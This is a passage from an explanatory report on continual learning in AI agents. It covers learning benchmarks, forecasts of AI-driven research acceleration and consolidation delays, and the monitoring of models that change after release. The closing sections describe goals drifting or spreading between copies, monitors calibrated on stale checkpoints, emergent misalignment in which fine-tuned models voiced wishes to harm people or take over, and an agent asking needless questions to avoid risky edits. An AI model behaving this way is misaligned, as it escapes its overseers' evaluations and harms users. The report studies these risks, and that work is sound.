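| GPT-5.4 | Plain context | 20.1 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8 | 14 |

Even the best system made only a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. The results support this fairly clearly for ACE, which cost the most and learned little, and for the notepad with these two models. But Mem0 tied with plain context at the same cost, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad did slightly better (9.4% against 6.2%, within the margin of error). A safer conclusion is that the memory systems added no learning overall.

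The sequences were also short, which favours plain context, because memory systems are meant for histories too long to keep in full. In an August talk at Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, Asawa left open whether plain context would get worse over hundreds or thousands of tasks (*Continual Learning Bench*, transcript, 2026).

How much the agents learned depended heavily on the task. The best system overall, Sonnet 4.6 with plain context, clearly improved at radio monitoring and sales forecasting but gained little in poker, software repair and the disease studies. In the database sequence, much of its gain came from its low scores in the run without memory, which were often zero.

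### When memory makes an agent worse

Five of the 12 systems played worse poker with memory than without it. Over the 120 hands, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) without memory and 115 with the notepad.

Some agents overreacted to the latest result. In the sales sequence, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for king-size beds in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. Its overall score fell from 0.945 to 0.936. It then decided it had underestimated demand, and its next forecast rose from 321 beds in 2036 to 580 in 2040. In effect, its learning rate was close to 1, so the latest observation outweighed all the earlier ones.

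Other agents failed to use information they already had. In the 15th disease report, one agent had to estimate survival for groups defined by traits that the current data did not include, such as family history. It had seen these traits in earlier studies, but it decided the definitions belonged to some other study and gave 28 of the 36 groups identical figures.

To see which problem was more common, Asawa and colleagues separated each system's gain on the first task after a change in conditions, when the agent had only older experience to use, from its gain on the tasks that followed. ACE and plain context with GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing on the first task, so they mostly learned each new situation from scratch. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad carried over the most but adapted less well to new information. The stability–plasticity dilemma therefore remains even when the weights are frozen,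 because an agent still has to decide how far to trust an old note when new evidence contradicts it.

Asawa suggested in the talk that a model may become confident in what it has written down and then be less likely to revise it. That would explain why more elaborate memory doesn't always help, though he offered it only as an intuition.

### Thirty games of Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found even less learning in a single board game. Its *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which agents repeatedly play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. An experienced person needs two to four hours for one playthrough, and can take dozens to master the game.

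The agents had the rulebook, a card database and a map. They played 10 or 30 times and knew that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count, so they could experiment in the rest. Epoch encouraged them to take notes. Over 30 playthroughs, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not visibly improve, and they stayed far below an experienced player's 20 out of 21 objectives.

One reason was poor tactics. Damage in this game, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Experts take about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, and random players take 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, so they played about eight rounds a day, compared with an expert's 15.

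The agents also explored very little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may let them complete twice as many objectives as the worst. There are 32 basic types of deck, but each model used a single type for between half and all of its practice playthroughs. Opus 4.8 tried far fewer types than the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1. An agent that always plays the same deck can't discover that another is better, however good its notes are.

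Epoch then gave the agents a strategy guide based on an experienced player's advice. With it, they completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives than agents that had ten playthroughs and only their own notes, a modest gain considering that the guide was close to an answer key. Epoch later wrote a better guide, with a specific deck and step-by-step instructions, which helped more. The models could therefore use good advice from their context, but they had much more trouble working it out for themselves.

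### Twelve hours on one task

Six days later, ByteDance's research group Seed published *EdgeBench* (2026), which seems to show the opposite. It has 134 tasks that an agent can work on for at least 12 hours. They cover science and machine learning (39 tasks), software (36), optimisation problems (19), professional work (19), formal mathematics (13) and games (8). Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task, according to the researchers' records.

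An agent can test its work freely and submit it to a hidden judge, which returns scores or other feedback. The researchers ran five models three times on each task and recorded the best result so far at each point.

| Model | Score after 2 hours | Score after 6 hours | Score after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
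| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

Progress on a single task was often jerky, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. The average over all the tasks, however, followed a smooth curve called a log-sigmoid:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time to reach half the ceiling, and β sets how steep the rise is. For Opus 4.8, a curve with S_max = 55, t_mid = 0.82 hours and β = 1 comes within 0.3 points of each of the three scores in the table. On that curve, another 12 hours of work would add less than two points.

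When the researchers fitted the curve to only the first 6.5 hours, it also predicted the rest of the run well, with a typical error of less than one point for every model. The same shape fitted runs of 28 and 72 hours on smaller sets of tasks. Other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, though, so the exact formula matters less than the general pattern of smooth progress that slows down.

ByteDance's researchers explain the curve by treating a task as a network of parts, in which solving one part helps with its neighbours. If x is the share already solved, progress depends on both what the agent can build on and what remains:

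change in x per unit of log t = β × x × (1 − x)

This leads to the log-sigmoid, but so does a process with no learning at all. Suppose an agent makes independent attempts at each task, with a constant chance λ per hour of succeeding. By time t, it will have solved the task with probability 1 − e^(−λt). If λ varies across tasks according to an exponential distribution with an average of 1/t_mid, the average share solved is

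t / (t + t_mid)

which is the log-sigmoid with β = 1 and a ceiling of 100%. The smooth curve is therefore not evidence that agents learn.

### Why the two July results differ

The two benchmarks tested some of the same models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so the difference can't come from the models. Much of it comes from the scoring. EdgeBench records an agent's best result so far, which can never fall, while EBR-bench at its launch counted the agent's average over the final playthroughs. Suppose an agent scores 5, 7, 4, 6, 8, 5, 6, 7, 5 and 6 in ten games. Its average is 6 in the first five games and 5.8 in the last five, so it has not improved, but its best score so far has risen from 5 to 8.

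An agent in EdgeBench also keeps its work, so if it has written half of a program, it can continue from there in the next hour. An agent in Earthborne Rangers starts each game afresh, with only its notes and summaries carried over. It also has to find out for itself what earns points, whereas the judge's feedback in EdgeBench often shows what needs fixing.

ByteDance's researchers checked whether their agents had just gotten lucky over repeated attempts. On 17 tasks, they compared one continuous 12-hour run of Opus 4.8 with the best of six independent two-hour runs. The continuous run scored 43.0, and the best of the shorter runs scored 36.1. Such luck can't explain the 6.9-point difference, but saved work might explain much of it, because each restart erased the agent's files as well as its experience. A better control would have kept the best files and erased only the notes and the conversation.

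A second comparison comes closer to that. Opus 4.8 worked on 42 tasks with either 200,000 or one million tokens of context, and with the same access to its files. The longer context raised the score by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. The benefit shrank slightly during the run, whereas one would expect it to grow if it came mainly from accumulated lessons. Seeing more of its own history may still have helped the model, but a longer context also lets it see more of the task's material at once, which helps from the start.

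More context did not reliably help in Earthborne Rangers either. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which describes later changes to the benchmark, reports results for models that compacted their context at 250,000 tokens instead of at a much higher threshold. Opus 4.8 scored 3.4 percentage points higher and GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher, but Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

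The best evidence of learning in EdgeBench comes from following a single run. A GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational waves, which came from two merging black holes. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the score by at least a tenth of a point. But the feedback showed that the curves for the black holes' speed and separation were the main weakness, so in the fifth hour the agent worked on them and raised their score from 64 to 89. Later it left the curves alone and fixed the remaining weaknesses. An agent trying things at random would not have done this. So agents could already use detailed feedback to improve a piece of work, even if they struggled to take general lessons from one game to the next.

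### How fast agents are getting better at this

ByteDance's researchers also estimated how quickly this ability is improving. They picked 18 tasks on which different models made similarly poor first attempts, scoring about 7 on average. They then measured how much each model improved in two hours, which they call learning speed. Learning speed rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and a trend line through the leading models has it doubling roughly every three months.

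Similar starting points remove some of the effect of prior knowledge. But the models may still have differed in how much they could achieve on a second attempt without learning anything from the first, and the test had no version without memory to check for this. The test also measures improvement per hour, so a model that works faster will seem to learn faster. More frequent attempts don't explain the whole trend, since newer models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements. The trend is good evidence that agents are getting better at improving their work within a few hours, but forecasters shouldn't treat it as a trend in sample efficiency.

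### Choosing what one task can teach the next

Experimenters can learn more by controlling how the tasks in a sequence are related. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues did this in AgentCL, a benchmark from June 2026. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes its controlled sequences in coding, deep research and language reasoning, which test an agent's memory and its ability to combine what it learned in different tasks. For example, if a third task needs a method from the first and a fact from the second, an agent might remember both and still fail to combine them, a failure that a sequence of unrelated tasks could not reveal.

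*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* separately measures whether earlier projects give an agent doing machine-learning research a better starting point, change how it explores, or improve its final result. EdgeBench's best-so-far score can't separate these effects because it follows a single piece of work.

Newer benchmarks also cover more kinds of work. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) has 120 sequences of five assignments each, drawn from 89 professional roles. The assignments within a sequence differ, so an agent has to recognise which parts of its experience still apply.

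### Results from the newest models

The July finding that agents don't improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers no longer holds. Epoch introduced its own version of the gain measure at the end of that month. It compares an agent's better score in the last two of ten playthroughs with its better score in a separate run of only two, where the agent knows that both count. Both figures are the better of two scores, so the longer run no longer benefits from having more chances at a lucky score. At first, these learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. An outside audit found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies.

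By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI observed that more capable models took better notes. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou later described Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, all available by early December, as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. None of these gains required changing the weights during play.

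The comparison with people is only approximate. Epoch recruited 15 volunteers, 13 of whom finished, and measured their learning as the difference between their first two games and their last two scored games. The volunteers knew their early games would not count, which may have lowered their first scores and made their learning look larger. The agents' short runs did not have this problem.

A high score in this game also doesn't always show broad learning. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch banned the card in September because it let players avoid much of the game's strategy. Discovering such a card through practice would still be learning on the job, though of a narrow kind.

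GPT-6 Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar puzzle worlds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each world in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. The number of actions taken is close to a measure of sample efficiency, so this is strong evidence that a model with frozen weights can learn some new things from very little experience.

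The other benchmarks do not yet include these models. On 25 November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the original 12 systems, none newer than Claude Opus 4.7. The newest model tested in ByteDance's paper is Opus 4.8, from May. The low gains on Continual Learning Bench therefore come from agents from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do much better.

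It is also unclear how long agents can keep learning from notes. Epoch stopped running 18 playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers in September because the extra practice had made little difference, but the models that learn most from practice came later. None of these comparisons included a system that updates its weights. Asawa expects context and notes to keep improving for another year or two, but believes learning in the weights will matter more in the long run. To test that, researchers would have to give both kinds of system the same sequence of tasks, long enough for notes to become unwieldy and for new training to start overwriting the old.

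## What a consolidation delay would do to fast self-improvement

Some forecasters expect AI systems to improve themselves fast enough to transform the world within a few years. They might do this by learning on the job once deployed, or by doing the research that produces better successors. If lasting learning needed weeks of consolidation, learning on the job would slow down, but AI research would slow down only if each successor took longer to train.

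### Patel's bottleneck

In a June 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the lack of on-the-job learning would delay the transformation and then make it more abrupt. He said he had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools out of language models to help produce his show, and he rated the models five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts. They improved within a session after he rewrote a few paragraphs for them, but lost what they had learned when it ended. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things over months of work.

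Patel compared using written notes to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The next student has to play from written instructions about what went wrong. He doubted that models could learn most jobs this way. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

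By the same argument, AI capabilities would jump once models can learn on the job, because a company could combine what every copy of a model learns into one set of weights. A person who learns accounting can't pass the skill directly to a colleague who is learning law. Patel thought a model that pooled its copies' learning might quickly become a superintelligence without any further advance in algorithms.

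By December 2025, he expected a more gradual change. He thought AI companies would soon release something they called continual learning, rivals would copy it, and human-level learning would take another five to ten years. He also expected diminishing returns from pooling experience, since the millionth AI consultant would rarely meet a problem that none of the others had seen.

### The replies

*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a response by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, collects several replies to the June essay. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but argued that other weaknesses mattered more for most useful tasks. In mid-2025, models working alone on software could not match a person given three hours, and Greenblatt thought this was usually because they were poor agents or got confused. He expected AI to fully automate AI research before it could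 match the sample efficiency of the best human learners.

Greenblatt also disputed Patel's claim that reinforcement learning differs in kind from how people learn at work. A person notices that something went well or badly and adjusts. A model can do the same, but it judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each attempt. These are differences of degree, and Greenblatt thought both were shrinking.

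Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. He reasoned that once AI can program better than any person, research will speed up so much that an advance one might otherwise expect in 2032 will arrive within months. On this view, AI research can speed up before AI learns on the job, and the faster research then produces that ability.

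In Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027*, developers add another round of fine-tuning every week, and later every day, using more and more data from real work. The method is crude in early 2027, and better ones replace it by the middle of the year. Daily updates are technically plausible, since Cursor reported a five-hour cycle in March 2026. The scenario also depends on the model keeping its older abilities through hundreds of such updates, and there is much less evidence for that.

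Patel complained that a programming agent would undo a hard-won optimisation after its context was compacted, because the summary left out the reason for the optimisation. Mowshowitz thought Patel had given up on notes too early and suggested putting the reason in a code comment, where the agent would see it again. Models have since become better at learning from notes, and on ByteDance's EdgeBench their learning speed doubled about every three months. This weakens the argument that useful learning must wait for weight changes, though tacit skills remain a problem.

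### Forecasts since then

The AI Futures Project's published forecasts depend mostly on progress in programming. Its main milestone, the Automated Coder, is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

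Their reasons included new results on the time horizon, which is the length of programming tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Both forecasters now thought the time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months, instead of the five and a half months they had previously estimated. None of their four listed reasons was about learning on the job.

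In November, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, if nobody slows development down. Its main evidence was again the speed of AI research.

### A possible overhang

An overhang is a stock of some resource that can't be used until a missing piece arrives, at which point progress jumps. Continual learning might be such a piece. Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon, about 3,300 times as many. If a machine could learn as much from each experience as a person does, using no more computation than a brain, one training run would provide enough computation for thousands of lifetimes of learning.

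Greenblatt concluded from this that such a machine would become vastly superhuman almost immediately, so for the outcome to be slower, machines would have to either learn less from each experience than people do or need more computing to learn from it. The calculation shows there is enough computing for a jump if machines match people on both counts, but it isn't evidence that anyone is close to building such machines.

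AI systems may also have an overhang of experience that they haven't fully learned from. If somebody found a much better way to learn from stored records of models' work, the first update could draw on years of records at once. A six-week consolidation time would delay the resulting jump in ability by six weeks but would not change its size.

### When pooled learning has to wait

The effect of a delay on pooled learning depends on whether the lessons build on one another. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each work eight hours a day. Together they collect 80,000 hours of experience every day, or about 40 working years. With a six-week delay, they still collect the same amount, but each update contains six weeks of experience, and the copies keep making the same mistakes between updates.

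With a six-week consolidation delay, copies that have 20 unrelated things to learn can learn them all from one update, after 42 days. But if the copies can learn each thing only after absorbing the one before, they need 20 updates in a row, which take 840 days. With a five-hour delay, the same 20 updates take just over four days.

Much work is in between. A sales agent can learn the habits of 500 customers at the same time, whereas a research agent may have to master one technique before it can see what is wrong with its next idea. Shared notes let copies pass on some lessons within seconds, so the delay would mainly affect skills that nobody can write down.

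### Ten generations

AI research is a chain of the same kind, because each generation of models helps to build the next. An invented example shows what a fixed delay would do to it. Suppose research on the first new generation takes 60 days, and each new model makes the following research 1.5 times as fast. Before a model can help, it has to go through consolidation, which always takes D days. If each step waits for the one before, n generations take

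total = 60 × (1 − (2/3)ⁿ) / (1 − 2/3) + n × D

Ten generations take 177 days of research plus 10 × D of delay. The table compares delays of five hours and 42 days per generation.

| Generation | Research (days) | Total with five-hour consolidation (days) | Total with 42-day consolidation (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60.2 | 102 |
| 2 | 40 | 40.2 | 82 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 12.1 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 43.6 |
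| All ten | 177 | 179 | 597 |

The tenth generation arrives 34 times as fast as the first with the short delay, but only 2.3 times as fast with the long one, even though the researchers speed up by the same amount in both cases. With the long delay, ten consolidation periods take 420 days, so ten generations would take at least that long even if research were instant.

The difference grows if the process continues. Without any delay, the research times shrink so quickly that an unlimited number of generations would fit into 180 days. Any fixed delay prevents this. A 42-day delay limits the pace to about nine generations a year, while a five-hour delay limits it to almost five a day.

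### Relaxing the assumptions

The example makes the delay look as powerful as possible by assuming that consolidation never speeds up and that everybody stops work until it ends. The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time and keeps the initial delay at 42 days.

| Assumption | Days for ten generations |
|---|---|
| Fixed delay, research waits | 597 |
| Half of the delay shrinks as fast as research does | 449 |
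| All of the delay shrinks as fast as research does | 301 |
| Research continues, one consolidation at a time | 492 |
| Research continues, several consolidations at once | 304 |
| Research waits, but five double-sized generations replace ten | 422 |

Consolidation could well speed up. If it consists of training, an algorithm that needs a quarter of the computing can produce an equally good model in a quarter of the time on the same chips. Companies may choose to train a bigger model instead of finishing sooner. Only steps that computing cannot shorten, such as waiting for people to react, would take as long as before.

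Research can also continue during consolidation, with the previous model as the assistant. In the example, work on the second generation starts on day 60. The first new model takes over as the assistant on day 102, and the work is finished by day 114, compared with day 142 if research had waited for the new model. If the company has enough hardware to consolidate several models at once, the delays add only 127 days to the total, about three consolidation periods instead of ten. If it can consolidate only one at a time, finished research soon has to wait for the hardware, and most of the floor returns.

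In the last row, the company saves up two generations' worth of improvements before each consolidation. The research takes longer because the assistant is out of date for more of it, but there are only five delays. So the company partly controls the number of periods in the floor.

### AI's part in building the next model

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that research can speed up a great deal without models that learn on the job. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor unaided. However, the amount of code is a poor measure of progress, because agents can write a lot of code that adds little.

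METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured progress more directly by examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance probably accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup.

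The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Still, in its public findings, METR doesn't attribute the acceleration to models that update their own weights as they work. This supports Greenblatt's prediction that AI could transform research before it learned like a person.

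Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used METR's findings to work out how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add up. If each used to supply half of the growth, and capability now grows twice as fast while compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic efficiency has to grow three times as fast.

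Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, then

rate of new ideas = √(labour × experiment compute)

and tripling the rate with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra settled on a very uncertain estimate of about ten times. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12.

On these figures, a roughly tenfold increase in labour has doubled progress, so other inputs already hold research back considerably. A consolidation delay would add another constraint. It would be harsher in one respect, because no amount of labour can shorten a fixed wait, whereas more labour always helps a little in Cotra's formula.

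METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a severe delay in training, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### Anthropic's six-week delay

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a real delay of the length used in the example. The company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision.

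The AI Futures Project added this six-week delay to its model of AI progress. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the forecasters thought was a slight underestimate. The median setback was therefore about 6% of the length of the delay.

One reason is that the company's staff and existing models keep looking for better algorithms during the delay, and the postponed training run can use whatever they find. The model arrives later but is better than it would have been. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this an algorithmic overhang and gives it as a reason not to make developers delay training.

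What the company loses is the help the new model would have given during those weeks. Suppose the model would have made research s times as fast. The time lost, measured at the new pace, is

42 × (1 − 1/s) days

If s is 1.06, this comes to about two and a half days, close to the AI Futures figure. Even if s is 1.5, as in the ten-generation example, it comes to 14 days. (This is a rough guide to the size of the effect, and the AI Futures model is much more detailed.)

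The other reason is that the delay happens only once, whereas every generation would face a consolidation requirement or a rule that developers must wait before using a new model.

Amodei nevertheless described six weeks as very substantial, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He was comparing it with the lead that one American AI company has over another, which is rarely more than a few months. A company that releases its next model six weeks late can lose customers to a rival even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

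### Delays that repeat

Waiting periods are the closest real proposal to a consolidation delay in each model generation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggested legally requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In both cases researchers have to keep using an older model, although the new one is already finished during a waiting period and still unfinished during consolidation.

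Lifland's team estimated the effect on two milestones, a Superhuman AI Researcher that would fully automate AI research and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

| Delay | Effect on full automation of AI research | Effect on automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days after every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days after every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

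The repeated 14-day wait has a much larger effect than the single six-week delay. It also affects the later milestone more than the earlier one, as we would expect if the delays add up over the generations.

The total delay is still shorter than the wait multiplied by the number of model generations. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticised the 14-day wait as far too short and assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations would be needed, which gives 84 days of waiting. But Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly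 behind.

A straight line between these two results suggests that a six-week (42-day) consolidation wait in every generation would add roughly 90 days. The overlapping version of the ten-generation example gave 127 days. Both are far below the 420 days that the wait adds when everybody stops for it.

### How much weight to give the delay

The best argument for taking a consolidation delay seriously is that it would matter most in the later stages of fast progress. While research on a new model takes months, a few weeks of consolidation hardly matter. Once AI has cut the research to days, the fixed delay determines how quickly new models arrive, and a model that is six weeks old may be several generations behind. elifland and romeo (2026) make a similar distinction in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They expect a cap on research computing to slow progress immediately,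 and they think forcing developers to use older models would have longer-term benefits.

Three months can also matter a lot on a short timeline. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in early 2028, a 90-day delay would add about a fifth to the time remaining as of November 2026. The delay would be longer if companies had too little hardware to train several generations at once, or if each generation had to gather experience from the world before the next could begin.

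Nobody has shown that AI systems need a consolidation delay. Successor models already take time to train, and forecasts based on past progress include that time, so a consolidation delay would change those forecasts only if it took longer than ordinary training. Even if AI systems did need one, researchers would be looking for ways around it at an accelerated pace, and developers could overlap generations or save up improvements for fewer, larger updates. Anthropic's acceleration also happened with whatever training delays its models already had.

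That side has the better evidence on AI research, so the biology of sleep is a poor reason to expect AI to automate that research later. The delay would matter more for the jump that Patel expects from learning on the job. If lasting skills take six weeks to consolidate, we should still expect large gains from pooled learning, but they would come in steps at least six weeks apart, and skills that build on one another would take many steps.

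## How to monitor a model that keeps changing

Developers usually test a model before release and assume that the results still hold while people use it, which is reasonable when the weights are frozen but not when the model keeps learning. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the example of CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and knows little about exploiting security flaws. It then learns from its users. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal often have a good reason, so it learns to refuse less. Six months later, the test results no longer describe CodeBot, although nobody attacked it or meant to change it.

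Testing before release also assumes that every user gets the same system. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, points out that copies that learn from different users diverge. Monitors of deployed models have a similar weakness, because developers calibrate them on the released checkpoint. They may raise false alarms about things the model has since learned to do properly, and miss new faults.

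Repeating the tests and the safety training after every update would help, but Chan argues in the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that current methods are too expensive to run that often. How much checking a model needs depends on how much its behaviour can change between checks.

### How goals could change after release

In a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, the main post on safety, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways an AI agent's goals could change after release.

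The first is that developers lose control over what the model learns from. During training, they can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour. An agent that learns on the job is in effect being trained again, this time to do well at whatever job it has. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales can become more manipulative. An agent might change in similar ways. In a milder case, Cursor's model learned to ask needless questions because that let it avoid risky edits.

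The second is value systematization, a term from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. An agent reflects on its values and comes to see them as special cases of something simpler and broader, much as some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. Conflicts between goals, such as being helpful and being harmless, could prompt this reflection, and so could uncertainty about what people want. The results might be admirable or terrible, and an agent with a memory store would carry them into later sessions.

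The third is that goals could spread between copies through the same shared notes or shared weights that would let copies pool their skills. The post cites Alex Mallen's argument that some goals are especially likely to spread. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its goals on to future copies, whereas an agent that only wants to finish today's task does not.

The evidence for the first route is much better than for the other two, because many experiments have shown that training a model on one thing can change its behaviour elsewhere. The post acknowledges that other researchers disagree with its view on whether agents will reflect on their highest-level goals at all.

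Continual learning also removes what the post calls the last-mover advantage of safety measures. Today, safety training comes near the end of development, so it can correct problems from earlier stages, and the weights don't change afterwards. A model that keeps learning from its work would continue to change after safety training. Before release, testers would have to simulate months of accumulated experience, which is hard because the memories build on one another. Leaving dangerous information out of the training data would also protect less, since an agent could learn it later.

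### Emergent misalignment

A small update can change a model's behavior on subjects unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and some of its answers to unrelated questions then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The second figure is the better estimate of how common the problem was. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose mattered more than the code itself.

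The effect doesn't occur in every model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and asked both to complete 240 neutral sentence openings. Comparing the two copies controls for the damage that any fine-tuning can do. Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one of the two runs. Large models seem more susceptible, which is worrying because companies are most likely to deploy those.

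Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints during training. In the seven affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, that checkpoint was step 8 of 40. Developers can therefore find a good place to stop by testing during an update. But a checkpoint counted as safe if its difference from the secure-code copy was not statistically significant, so the tests could have missed smaller shifts.

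The training material matters too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. When fine-tuned on insecure code, a slightly older Llama model of the same size was among the models that showed the effect in only one run.

The damage is partly predictable, which may be the most useful result for monitoring. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The closer the question was, the worse the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour across 12 combinations of model and dataset. So an overseer who knows what a model has just learned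 can start by testing it with questions on related subjects.

These experiments used deliberately harmful data, which most users won't supply. But ordinary rewards can also affect behavior beyond what they target. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model whose developer had rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality, which made it talk about goblins more often. That change was harmless, but a test suite written beforehand is unlikely to have checked for it.

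### Agents that drift as they remember

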